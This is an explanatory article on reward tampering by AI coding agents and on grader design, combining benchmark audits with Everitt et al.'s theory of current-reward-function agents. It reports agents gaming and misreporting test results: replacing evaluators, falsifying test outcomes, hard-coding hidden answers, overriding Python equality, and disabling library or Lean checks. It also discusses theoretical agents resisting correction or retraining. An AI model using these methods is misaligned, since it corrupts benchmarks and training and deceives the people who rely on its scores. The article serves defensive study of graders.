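# Out-of-reach graders for coding agents and the guarantee of current-reward-function designs

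## Coding agents, their graders and the guarantee in question

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that does programming work on its own. It receives an instruction in ordinary English, then opens files, writes code, runs commands and reads their output until it declares the work finished. Developers test such agents on hundreds or thousands of tasks. Nobody can read that many attempts, so developers leave the scoring to another program, the grader. (Papers also call it a verifier, a scorer, a judge or an oracle.)

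People use the score to compare systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and companies look at benchmark scores when they choose which model to deploy. Developers also use the score to train agents through reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure makes the actions that brought a high reward more likely. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a set-up in which a training library runs the grader once after each attempt and uses its score directly as the reward. If the grader wrongly passes an attempt, the benchmark score will be too high, or, in training, the agent will become more likely to repeat whatever behaviour produced the pass.

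*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task people want done, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually gets. A program or model called the implemented reward function computes the observed reward from information about the world. For a coding agent, that program is the grader.

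### From the instruction to the score

A process is a running program with its own memory. A container is an environment with its own files and installed software that keeps the processes inside it separate from the rest of the machine. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. When a process ends, it returns a whole number called the exit code; by convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. Hidden tests are ones the agent is not supposed to see while it works.

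Harbor, a framework from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench, puts these parts together in a typical way. A task, in Harbor's *Overview*, consists of an instruction, an environment and a test script. Suppose the instruction is to write a function `median(xs)` that returns the median of a list of numbers. The task author has prepared three hidden cases: `[3,1,2]` should give 2, `[4,1,3,2]` should give 2.5, and `[5]` should give 5. An attempt scores 1 if all three results match and 0 otherwise. Under the format in Harbor's *Task Structure*, grading could then run as follows:

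1. Harbor starts a container, and the agent works in it until it has written a file with its version of `median`.
2. Harbor copies the tests into the container. They arrive only now, which is what keeps them hidden.
3. The test script starts a test runner. The runner loads the agent's file into its own process, calls `median([3,1,2])`, compares the returned value with 2, and does the same for the other two cases.
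4. The runner ends, with exit code 0 if every comparison held.
5. The script looks at the exit code and writes 1 or 0 into a reward file.
6. Harbor reads the number in that file, and this is the score.

By default, grading takes place in the container where the agent worked, with the tools it installed and the files it left still there, according to Harbor's full documentation. Task authors can instead choose a separate grader environment, an option Harbor (2026) introduced in May. Only declared files then pass from the agent's container to the grader's environment. Those files are the submission, and the declared channel is the handoff.

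Several other frameworks also grade close to where the agent worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a Task Standard in which the scoring code runs in the agent's container, and separate user accounts act as the barrier. The SWE-Lancer benchmark reuses the agent's machine for grading. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) review these designs in *Who Grades the Agent?* and object that in each case the scorer's code may be sound, but it takes its measurements in a place the agent controls.

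### Three ways to a false pass

An agent can get a 1 on the median task without writing a working `median`, and the ways to do this differ in what they leave intact.

The agent can change the comparison by altering the test code, or a tool the test code depends on, so that any returned value counts as equal to 2. This is reward-function tampering, because the rule that produces the score is no longer the rule the author wrote. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR's tests in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that accepted every submission.

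The agent can also leave the rule alone and feed it false input, which is called reward-input tampering. Suppose the agent's code, once loaded, causes the test runner to report three passes although `median` never returned a correct value. The script that turns an exit code into a 1 or a 0 still works as written, but it receives a false exit code. SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, has had this weakness. A submission could include a file that overwrote the reported outcome of each test, so that, as Houlamy and colleagues put it, correct tests produced false reports.

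The agent can also hard-code the answers by writing a function that returns 2, 2.5 and 5 for the three lists in the hidden cases and does nothing sensible with any other list. The comparison is intact and the report is true, since `median([3,1,2])` did return 2, but the test author chose too few cases to tell a median function from a lookup table. This is gaming, and it means that even a perfectly protected grader can give a worthless score.

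The borders between these categories depend partly on what one counts as part of the reward function. If it covers only the step from exit code to score, a falsified test outcome corrupts its input. If it also covers the test runner, the same act may count as a change to the function itself. Everitt and colleagues accept this, since their definition of reward-function tampering depends on first deciding which part of the environment to treat as the implemented reward function. They also class input tampering as a kind of gaming. A narrower use of "gaming" that excludes input tampering is more useful to anyone who builds a grader, because moving or sealing the grader is a remedy for tampering, whereas gaming calls for better tests.

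An agent must know the hidden answers to hard-code them, and it may get them by reading something it should not. METR reported a model that inspected the running program to retrieve an answer the scorer had already calculated. Such a leak breaks the secrecy of the tests without changing the reward function or falsifying its input, so passing the tests this way is still gaming. Houlamy and colleagues put leaks in a separate class, which makes sense for builders because keeping answers secret and protecting the comparison from tampering are separate tasks.

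Keeping tests secret also catches less cheating than one might hope. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems with test files that the agents could read and edit. For each problem they held back 30% of the test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents. They did not tell the agents to cheat. On the 145 problems with sound tests, hard-coding was rare, occurring in 0.7% of attempts by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, 2.1% by Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and none by Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the nine problems whose tests contradicted the instruction or rejected valid answers, the same agents hard-coded four, three and two times respectively. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but hard-coding was clearly more common on them. The hidden tests caught only some of the cheating. In three attempts,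 Claude Code used a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general but passed every visible and hidden case, because the cases were badly spread. The median task has the same flaw, since a function that works only on lists of up to four numbers would pass all three of its hidden cases.

### What the theory assumes and what a code grader does

Reinforcement learning theory seems to offer a remedy for the root cause of tampering. Under current-reward-function optimization, an agent design that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent scores predicted futures with its present reward function, even if that function will later change. If such an agent, working on the median task, considers rewriting the comparison, it evaluates the resulting future with the present comparison. A broken `median` still fails that comparison, so the agent gains nothing from the rewrite. This guarantee concerns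 what the agent has reason to do, and it holds only under certain assumptions. Its attraction is that it does not weaken as agents become more capable, because an agent of this design that is better at finding ways to tamper still has no more reason to use them.

Builders of coding tasks seek a similar result by fixing the grader before the agent starts and putting it where the agent cannot edit it. The agent may still have good reason to get past this barrier. Everitt and colleagues did not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

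Both routes still assume that, apart from the work being evaluated, the evaluation depends on nothing the agent can alter. A reward function on paper easily meets this condition, because it takes a description of the world and returns a number, and the description does not run. The median grader has no such description. It has to execute the agent's code to determine what `median([3,1,2])` returns, so code the agent wrote runs inside the evaluation. Houlamy and colleagues regard this as the difficult part of grading in general. Once the code runs, it can report false results, modify the tests around it or interfere with the process that collects its output. A separate grader environment does not solve the problem by itself, because the submission has to run there too. This leaves open how much of the theoretical guarantee a grader can keep if it must execute the code it is judging.

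### The 2026 audit of terminal tasks

The question matters in practice because graders in actual use are not hard to fool. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work, which an agent does by typing commands. The researchers told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to look for shortcuts that would pass the grader without solving the task, and did not give them the grader's source code. The audit found at least one confirmed hack in each of 409 tasks, or 22% of the total.

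An agent told to cheat may still solve the task honestly, so the hacks had to be confirmed. A language model judged each of the 4,848 attempts that passed and marked 3,632 of them as hacks. The remaining 1,216 were honest solutions, most of them from Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then checked by hand the first 49 environments in which the judge had found a hack, and agreed with it every time. This is good evidence that the hacks it found were real, although even with a random sample, 49 agreements out of 49 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

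The count of environments is less firm than the count of attempts. Two earlier papers from overlapping teams use the same 3,632 hacks but report fewer environments. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) identifies 395 suspect tasks from over 40,000 trials and confirms 331 of them after a second round of attacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%, though the 1,968 includes some tasks that appear in more than one benchmark. The gap between 323 and 409 lies entirely in the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. A cautious estimate of the overall share is between 16% and 22%, but neither figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is firm enough to rely on. Its successor, version 2.1, revised 28 of the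 89 tasks after a community review, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes.

The 22% measures what an agent can do to these graders when it is trying to attack them. It does not measure how often an agent with ordinary instructions would do so, and the low rates that Gabor and colleagues found on sound problems suggest that this rate can be much lower. The 22% could also be exceeded, because the attackers worked without the source, and a stronger model or one that can read the grader may succeed on tasks where they failed. The same authors later tested this in their experiments on repairing graders.

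Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into categories, with many attempts falling into more than one. In 428 attempts the agent replaced or patched system programs or standard libraries, and in 529 it found and read the grader's source or an answer key. Keeping the grader and its answers in a separate environment would prevent much of this. But by far the largest category, with 2,243 attempts, consists of submissions that pass the tests and contain no real logic. One agent in the audit, asked for a script to monitor disk health, wrote one that ignored the diagnostic data and reported each disk as healthy or failing according to its file name. That script needs no access to the grader, so it will pass the same tests in a separate environment too.

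## What current-reward-function designs promise, and on what assumptions

The theoretical promise is a result about a mathematical model, which Everitt and colleagues made by changing one feature of the standard model. Reinforcement learning theory usually places an agent in a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The next state depends only on Sₜ and Aₜ, perhaps with some chance involved. A reward function gives a number for each state, and the agent tries to collect the largest total by the last step. In the standard model, the reward function is outside the world and never changes. Everitt and colleagues put it inside the world, where the agent's actions can affect it.

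### A reward function the agent can reach

They do this by giving the reward function a setting, Θ, which one can think of as its source code or the weights in its formula. At step t, the setting is Θₜ and the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ∗), where Θ∗ is the setting people want. The next setting, Θₜ₊₁, can depend on the current setting, the intended one, the state and the agent's action. The setup can therefore represent both a user correcting the function and an agent interfering with it.

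Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. At each step the reward is

Rₜ = (diamond parameter) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. People want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each parameter also has a tile on the grid, and its sign switches when the agent stands on that tile.

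Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and both parameters start at their intended values. The agent can spend two steps pushing a diamond into the goal area and leave it there for the other eight, which earns 8 points. It can instead step on the rock tile, which makes rocks count +1, and then push in a diamond and a rock. This takes five steps, and the agent observes 2 points in each of the remaining five. Because that totals 10 points, an agent that maximises observed reward will tamper.

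Current-reward-function optimization changes what the agent adds up. At step k, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over all steps t after k.

Here each future state gets its score from the function that will be in force at that time. The redesigned agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over the same steps.

Under the current reward function, a rock still counts as −1, so each step with a diamond and a rock in the goal area is worth 1 − 1 = 0. The tampering plan scores 0 and the honest plan scores 8, so the agent picks the honest plan, even though no rule forbids it from stepping on the tile.

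To plan this way, an agent must be able to find out what reward the current function would give for a state that has not occurred. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, and an ordinary learner lacks it. They compared the two kinds of agent on a similar grid, where the agent could push a word around and so redefine which objects earned reward. The standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more observed reward, so it would have looked better on the reward curves alone. The current-reward-function agent did not tamper and did much better at gathering diamonds.

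### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to generalise from one grid. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may directly influence Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about as a means to reward. The agent must be able to cause it, and it must in turn raise the reward, so an agent can have an instrumental goal to change X only if the diagram has a directed path from one of its decisions through X to a reward. In the standard agent's diagram, two such paths lead from the action A₁ to the reward R₂. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents moving a diamond, which is how people want the agent to earn reward. The path A₁ → Θ₂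 → R₂ represents changing the reward function. Current-reward-function optimization removes this second path by making the reward that the agent maximises at step 1 depend on Θ₁ instead of Θ₂.

If no path leads from X to the reward, nothing the agent does to X can affect its reward, but a path shows only that an effect is possible. On a grid without rocks, for instance, the arrow from the rock parameter to the reward is still there, but the agent gains nothing by switching the parameter. In Claim 1, Everitt and colleagues therefore say only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. They mention one exception, a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

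The proof also depends on the diagram being accurate, which requires getting the causal relationships right, as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. If whoever draws it overlooks an arrow, the diagram will seem to rule out an incentive that exists.

The order of events also matters. An agent that scores the future with Θ₁ would gain if Θ₁ were more generous, so in a sense it still has an incentive to change the function. It cannot act on that incentive because Θ₁ is already in place when it chooses A₁.

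### When the function changes along the way

A current-reward-function agent uses Θ₁ at step 1 and Θ₆ at step 6. If the reward function changes in between, the agent may undo its own work. For example, it may carry rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and distinguish two designs by how they deal with it.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that it will choose later actions according to whatever reward function is in force at the time. It plans backwards from the last step, working out the best action at each step for every possible state and reward-function setting. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, so it only has to compare whole plans, without predicting future settings. If the reward function changes,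 the agent then acts according to the new one.

TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents act differently if a user is going to reverse both parameters after step 5 and the agent can prevent this with a two-step detour. The honest plan, which skips the detour, puts the diamond in the goal area from step 3 onwards. A TI-considering agent expects to remove the diamond after the change, so it values the honest plan at no more than the 3 points from steps 3 to 5. The detour leaves six steps with the diamond in place, worth 6 points, so the agent takes it and prevents the change. A TI-ignoring agent values the honest plan at 8 points, as though the diamond would stay until the end, and the detour at 6. It therefore follows the honest plan, and the user makes the change.

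Claim 2 states that, under the assumptions set out below, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have regarding its implemented reward function is to preserve it. Claim 3 states that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function.

Claim 2 guarantees less than it may seem to. In this version of Everitt and colleagues' grid, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, which corrects it. The optimal TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking the conditions under which the user expects the reward function to match the intention. One of those conditions on this grid is that the agent does not walk around the user, so by their definition this agent tampers without touching a parameter. The optimal TI-ignoring agent does not avoid the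 user and gathers diamonds in the end.

A TI-ignoring agent has a different weakness: it has no reason to protect its reward function. If the shortest route to a diamond crosses the rock tile, the agent will take that route and choose its next action using the altered function. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it matters more to guard the function against accidents or to let users change it.

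### What the claims assume

Claim 2 assumes that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. Claim 3 assumes only that it is private and state-based.

A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent may benefit from changing it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate. On the grid, a gate that opens only while the rock parameter is +1 would have a similar effect. If there were a diamond behind the gate, the agent would have reason to switch the parameter to +1, even though it still scores rocks at −1.

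An uninformative reward function adds no information about how the world will respond to actions to what the agent already has from the state. Without this assumption, a TI-considering agent might change the function just to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful. A TI-ignoring agent lacks this motive because it plans as if it would never observe the function's later settings.

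A state-based function rewards each step according to the state at that step, not the setting in force at the time. Suppose the present function gave 2 extra points for every step at which the rock parameter is +1. The tampering plan would then earn at least 10 points under the present function, against 8 for the honest plan, so the redesign would not remove the incentive to tamper.

Everitt and colleagues accept that many real situations will not fully satisfy these conditions, and recommend judging case by case how far each condition fails and what follows. They also assume that the agent maximises the sum its designers wrote down. They do not address the possibility that a trained network might pursue some other goal, or how to turn the design into practical learning algorithms.

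### Earlier versions of the argument

The central idea is older than this model. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. That code includes its utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. The program can replace this function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering.

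In 2011, Daniel Dewey objected to reinforcement learning because an agent built to maximise the rewards it receives will rearrange its surroundings to get them, whether or not this serves its designers. He therefore proposed a similar design, in which agents apply a utility function directly to the histories they predict. These agents can also assign probabilities to several candidate utility functions and update those probabilities as they learn.

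Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent free to replace its own decision rule, including the utility function behind it, will keep the one it has. The proof assumes that the agent switches only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the requirement of strict improvement. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal way of acting leaves the agent unmodified, while their theorem covers every optimal way of acting, including those that break ties arbitrarily. Their result is more useful for safety because a designer wants to know that nothing can go wrong.

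The 2016 paper compares three agents, using the example of a chess program that can replace its own utility function through a bug in its text interface.

- The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the function it will have then. If utility is at most 1 per step and each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the best possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent reaches this total by installing a function that always returns 1, however badly it then plays.
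- The ignorant agent uses its current function but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now. It is indifferent to self-modification and may turn itself into a bad player by accident.
- The realistic agent uses its current function and predicts correctly how a modified version of itself would act. It sees that a version with constant utility would win fewer games, and leaves the function alone.

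The proof for the realistic agent goes step by step. Installing a successor that would act worse by the original utility function has a lower value, so an agent that chooses optimally does not do it. The same reasoning then applies to the successor it does choose. The result covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since these agents are defined as maximising the original utility.

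The 2016 paper's realistic agent later became the TI-considering agent, and its ignorant agent reasons much like a TI-ignoring one. The 2016 paper treats the ignorant agent's reasoning as a defect, while the 2021 paper offers similar reasoning as a solution, because the two papers use different standards. The 2016 paper judges agents by how well they perform according to the initial utility function, which it assumes is right. The 2021 paper's standard also includes whether users can correct a function that started out wrong.

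### Tampering with the function's information

Even the realistic chess program might alter the software that runs the board so that it reports wins. The 2016 paper acknowledges in a footnote that its theorem does not rule out this kind of tampering with the reward function's inputs.

Ring and Orseau modelled this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They considered four kinds of agent and argued, though not always with full proofs, that three would use the box. A reinforcement learning agent uses it to set its reward to the maximum of 1. If the agent expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For an agent that averages 0.8, this threshold is about 83%.

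The goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's analysis matters more for frozen evaluators, because its utility function never changes. That function returns 1 when the observations show that the goal has been reached, so the agent uses the delusion box to produce those observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it would learn nothing from observations it had fabricated. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using the box.

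Everitt and colleagues model this kind of tampering with a second parameter. In Claims 1 to 3, the reward function depends directly on the state of the world. A real reward function has to rely on an observation Oₜ, and the observation parameter Θᴼₜ describes how task-relevant facts translate into that observation: Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ). Some variation in Θᴼₜ is harmless, as when a camera turns, but the agent tampers if it pushes Θᴼₜ outside the range the designers intended. The agent may gain by doing so because its action can affect its reward along the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂. Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper in this way.

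On the grid for this case, the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. Suppose the agent needs five of its ten steps to put four fakes in view and reach the goal area. It then earns 4 points in each of the remaining five steps, for a total of 20, compared with 8 without the fakes. The current reward function gave the plan with the rock tile 0 points, but it gives this plan the full 20, so using it to score future steps doesn't stop the agent from adding fakes.

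Sharing its observations with the reward function can restrain the agent, because the pictures then also hide things the agent needs to see. If the function has its own source of information, the agent has a stronger incentive to corrupt that source, since it can do so and still keep a clear view for itself.

**History-based rewards.** One remedy is to give the reward function all past observations and actions as input. Claim 7 states that if some deterministic way of acting reliably accomplishes the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids reward-input tampering. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has acted in exactly that way. On the grid, it would reward one step up, one step to the right, and then standing still. But whoever can write this function already knows how to do the task and could program the solution directly. Designers need a function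 that recognises a finished task however the agent went about it, and the claim does not show how to find one. A history-based function also cannot prevent its own replacement, because once it is gone it can no longer withhold reward. It has to be combined with a design such as current-reward-function optimization.

**Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs.** Hibbard proposed the other remedy, computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value. The agent earns a point whenever its previous action matches the variable. By watching the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the variable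 and averages 0.5, so it has reason to keep watching.

The agent in this example behaves well because it needs fresh information. Hibbard notes that an agent that has learned an accurate model of a fully deterministic environment no longer gains by observing it. The designer must also describe what is valuable before the agent has learned its model, in terms that will match something in that model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the same proposal, grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

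Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's proposal into general claims. An agent's predictive model summarizes the agent's observations and actions as a belief state Bₜ, and the reward becomes R(Bₜ; Θ), which makes the predictive model a possible target as well. For example, a model might record 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, so it might resist further training. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a private model.

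The solution to reward-input tampering in Claim 9 works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can earn reward by getting into those belief states. The agent's observations must also show, at least sometimes, how the task is going, because its beliefs contain no information that its history lacks. Everitt and colleagues consider correct interpretation possible in principle, since the relation between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable if the agent leaves its predictive model alone, but they do not offer a method for it.

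### The easy and the hard problem

Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading, an older term for an agent taking control of its own reward, into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem arises because a standard agent predicts its reward system's output and acts to increase that output. The solution is to evaluate plans with the reward system itself instead of predicting its output. Dewey's agents and current-reward-function agents both do this.

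The hard problem remains when nobody can write down what people value as a function the agent could run. The agent must then rely on something like an estimate of how much a human likes a plan, and it can usually manipulate either the estimate or the human. Demski's example is a system that learns from labelled examples what it means to build a bridge. If it judges by its camera, it will accept a video of a bridge. Judging by its model of the physical world prevents this, but the system may still conclude that "building a bridge" means "whatever people labelled as building a bridge". That reading fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and more examples cannot correct it because nobody can label the same example both positive and negative.

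Everitt and colleagues address part of this with agents that learn the intended function from data people provide. Such agents have reason only to make the data, or the function inferred from it, more informative (Claims 4 and 5). This is mostly desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could go as far as interrogating the user by force.

### Where a frozen evaluator fits

A frozen evaluator avoids the part of the hard problem that comes from learning, because its designers write the function down before the agent acts. In the model, this is the special case where Θ never changes. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe the redesigned agent as using the "current or initial reward function", and with a frozen evaluator these are the same. If Θₜ equals Θₖ at every step, the sums Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) are equal, so a standard agent maximises the same quantity as a current-reward-function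 agent. Time-inconsistency disappears, and it makes no difference whether the agent considers it.

However, the two approaches remove different arrows from the diagram. Current-reward-function optimization removes the link from future settings to the reward the agent maximises, so the agent gains nothing by changing the function, however easy that is. Freezing removes the link from the agent's actions to future settings but leaves the gain from tampering in place, so the barrier has to hold. Suppose a standard agent in the ten-step example believes that an attempt to switch the rock parameter would succeed with probability p, and that a failed attempt would earn nothing. It will try if 10p > 8, so if p is above 80%. If successful tampering were worth 100 points, the threshold would fall to 8%, whereas a current-reward-function agent would not try even if it were certain to succeed.

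Freezing also prevents the designers from correcting the function while the agent works. On the grid where the function starts out rewarding rocks, a frozen version would keep rewarding them until the designers could repair it between episodes. Freezing Θ also does not protect Θᴼ. A function that nobody can edit will still reward pictures of diamonds, so a frozen evaluator needs a separate safeguard for the information it receives.

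Everitt and colleagues explicitly say that their designs don't address misspecified rewards. The designs keep tampering from being a means to reward, but they leave open how to write a good reward function. Suppose people want whole diamonds but the reward function counts pieces. An agent that breaks a diamond into four and keeps the pieces in the goal area for eight steps earns 32 points, instead of the 8 it would earn with the diamond whole. Both a frozen evaluator and a current-reward-function agent would rank this gaming plan above the honest one.

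## Drawing the causal diagram of a code grader

A frozen evaluator's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot reach the evaluator, but a code grader has to run the agent's program somewhere. A causal influence diagram can show whether that program reaches the comparison that decides the score. The builder lists the variables, draws arrows to show which influence which, and then looks for paths from the agent's actions to the score.

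### Variables and arrows

A grader that runs a submission once needs six variables:

- A is everything the agent does during the attempt.
- C is the submission.
- E is the evaluation environment, meaning the files, tools and processes around the submission while it runs.
- O is the observation, meaning the values that reach the comparison as the results of running the submission.
- Θ is the expected answers and the comparison rule, including the code that counts the comparisons and writes the score.
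- R is the score.

An attempt consists of many actions, but a single node can represent all of them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a whole way of acting as one decision, which keeps the diagram small.

The diagram has two copies of Θ because Θ may change before the grader computes the score. Θ₁ is what the task author wrote, and Θ₂ is what the grader uses. If the evaluator is frozen, the only arrow into Θ₂ comes from Θ₁. E has the same role as the observation parameter Θᴼ on the grid, since it determines how the real behaviour of the submitted `median` translates into the values the grader compares.

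An arrow from X to Y belongs in the diagram if changing X could change Y while everything else stays the same. It is safer to start with every arrow and erase one only for a stated reason. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful checklist for this. It divides a benchmark run into set-up, the agent's work, the handoff, computing the outcome, collecting the score and releasing the results. At each stage, a builder can ask what the agent could see or change, what crossed a boundary, where the score came from and what information went back to the agent.

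Their tool builds a graph from a task's files and settings and traces the agent's influence through it. A file that passes through the permitted handoff still counts as under the agent's influence until a rule makes it safe. This is the right default for a code grader, because a file the agent is allowed to hand over can still have harmful contents.

### Three diagrams of the median task

The table lists the arrows for three ways of grading the median task. In the workspace arrangement, the tests run in the container where the agent worked. In the shared-process arrangement, the tests run in a separate grader environment, but the test runner loads the submission into its own process. In the outside-judge arrangement, a separate environment runs the submission and returns values, and a judge outside that environment holds the expected answers and compares the returned values with them.

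| Arrow | Meaning for the median task | Workspace | Shared process | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | The agent writes `median` | yes | yes | yes |
| A → E | Tools and files the agent left behind are present during grading | yes | no | no |
| A → Θ₂ | The agent edits the tests | yes | no | no |
| C → E | The submission changes its surroundings as it runs | yes | yes | yes |
| C → Θ₂, E → Θ₂ | The submission, or something it changed, takes part in the comparison | yes | yes | no |
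| Θ₁ → E | The expected answers lie where the submission runs | yes | yes | no |
| C → O, E → O | The returned values depend on the submission and its surroundings | yes | yes | yes |
| Θ₁ → Θ₂ | The author's rule carries over to grading | yes | yes | yes |
| O → R, Θ₂ → R | The comparison produces the score | yes | yes | yes |

All three diagrams contain the path A → C → O → R, through which the agent earns its score by honest work. They differ in how the agent can reach Θ₂.

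**Tests in the workspace.** Here the agent can change the comparison directly, along the path A → Θ₂ → R. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately creates this situation to study reward hacking, giving a model write access to the evaluation environment during training. The model replaces the checks in the test function with print statements that always pass. The paper does not claim that real coding systems usually work this way, since denying an agent access to its tests is fairly simple.

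Harbor's default removes the direct arrow by copying the tests in after the agent has finished. The path A → E → Θ₂ remains because the tests still depend on tools in the agent's container. Houlamy and colleagues describe an agent that replaced a download utility in the container. When the test set-up later called that utility, the replacement installed a modified test runner that reported success regardless of the agent's work.

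A builder might add a check that fails any attempt in which the tests have changed, but the check provides no protection if the agent can edit it too. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a part of the world "unenforceable", because once the agent has modified its reward function's implementation, the function may no longer penalise the modification.

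Suppose the builder moves grading to a clean container and passes on only the file with `median`. This removes the arrows A → E and A → Θ₂, and the agent has stopped working before grading begins. However, Everitt and colleagues note that reward tampering can occur whenever an agent acts in the environment where the rewards are computed. The agent's code does this when the test runner loads it into its own process. The path A → C → Θ₂ → R is therefore open during grading, even though the agent could not touch the tests while it worked.

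A submission can change how the test `median([3,1,2]) == 2` is scored without editing any of the grader's files. In Python, a returned object can define for itself what "equal" means, so if `median` returns an object that counts as equal to everything, the submission has supplied part of the comparison rule. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies this mechanism and two others that a common Python test framework allows. In one, the submission ends the test process early with an exit code that means success. In the other, it includes a configuration file that makes the framework report failed tests as passed. All three change how the grader turns returned values into a score, so with Θ defined as above they are function tampering.

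A repair history from Zeng and colleagues shows how persistent this path can be. The task was to correct a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. Grading took place in a fresh container, but the container received the whole project directory, so the submitted tests could replace the real ones. An automated repair program then let through only one source file and added tests the agent did not control. The next attack disabled a comparison function in NumPy, a library those tests used. The program responded by writing its own comparison function, and after another attack overwrote that, it moved the checks directly into the test code. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests or ended the run early.

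In a separate evaluation, Claude Opus 5, which could read the grader's source, failed in all three attempts against the final version. It succeeded in all three against a version that had been repaired only once and still relied on NumPy's comparison functions. Three attempts per version is a small sample, but the difference fits the diagram, since the weaker version still had an arrow from C to Θ₂.

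The path can run through a build instead of a test process. Zheng and colleagues report a task in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The grader ran in isolation, applied the submitted changes exactly as declared and rebuilt the project from scratch. The submitted source switched off the check the grader relied on, and an invalid proof received full marks.

Isolation therefore does not necessarily turn function tampering into input tampering. In these cases, the submission still tampered with the function by altering the comparison during grading, whereas before isolation the agent could have altered it during its work.

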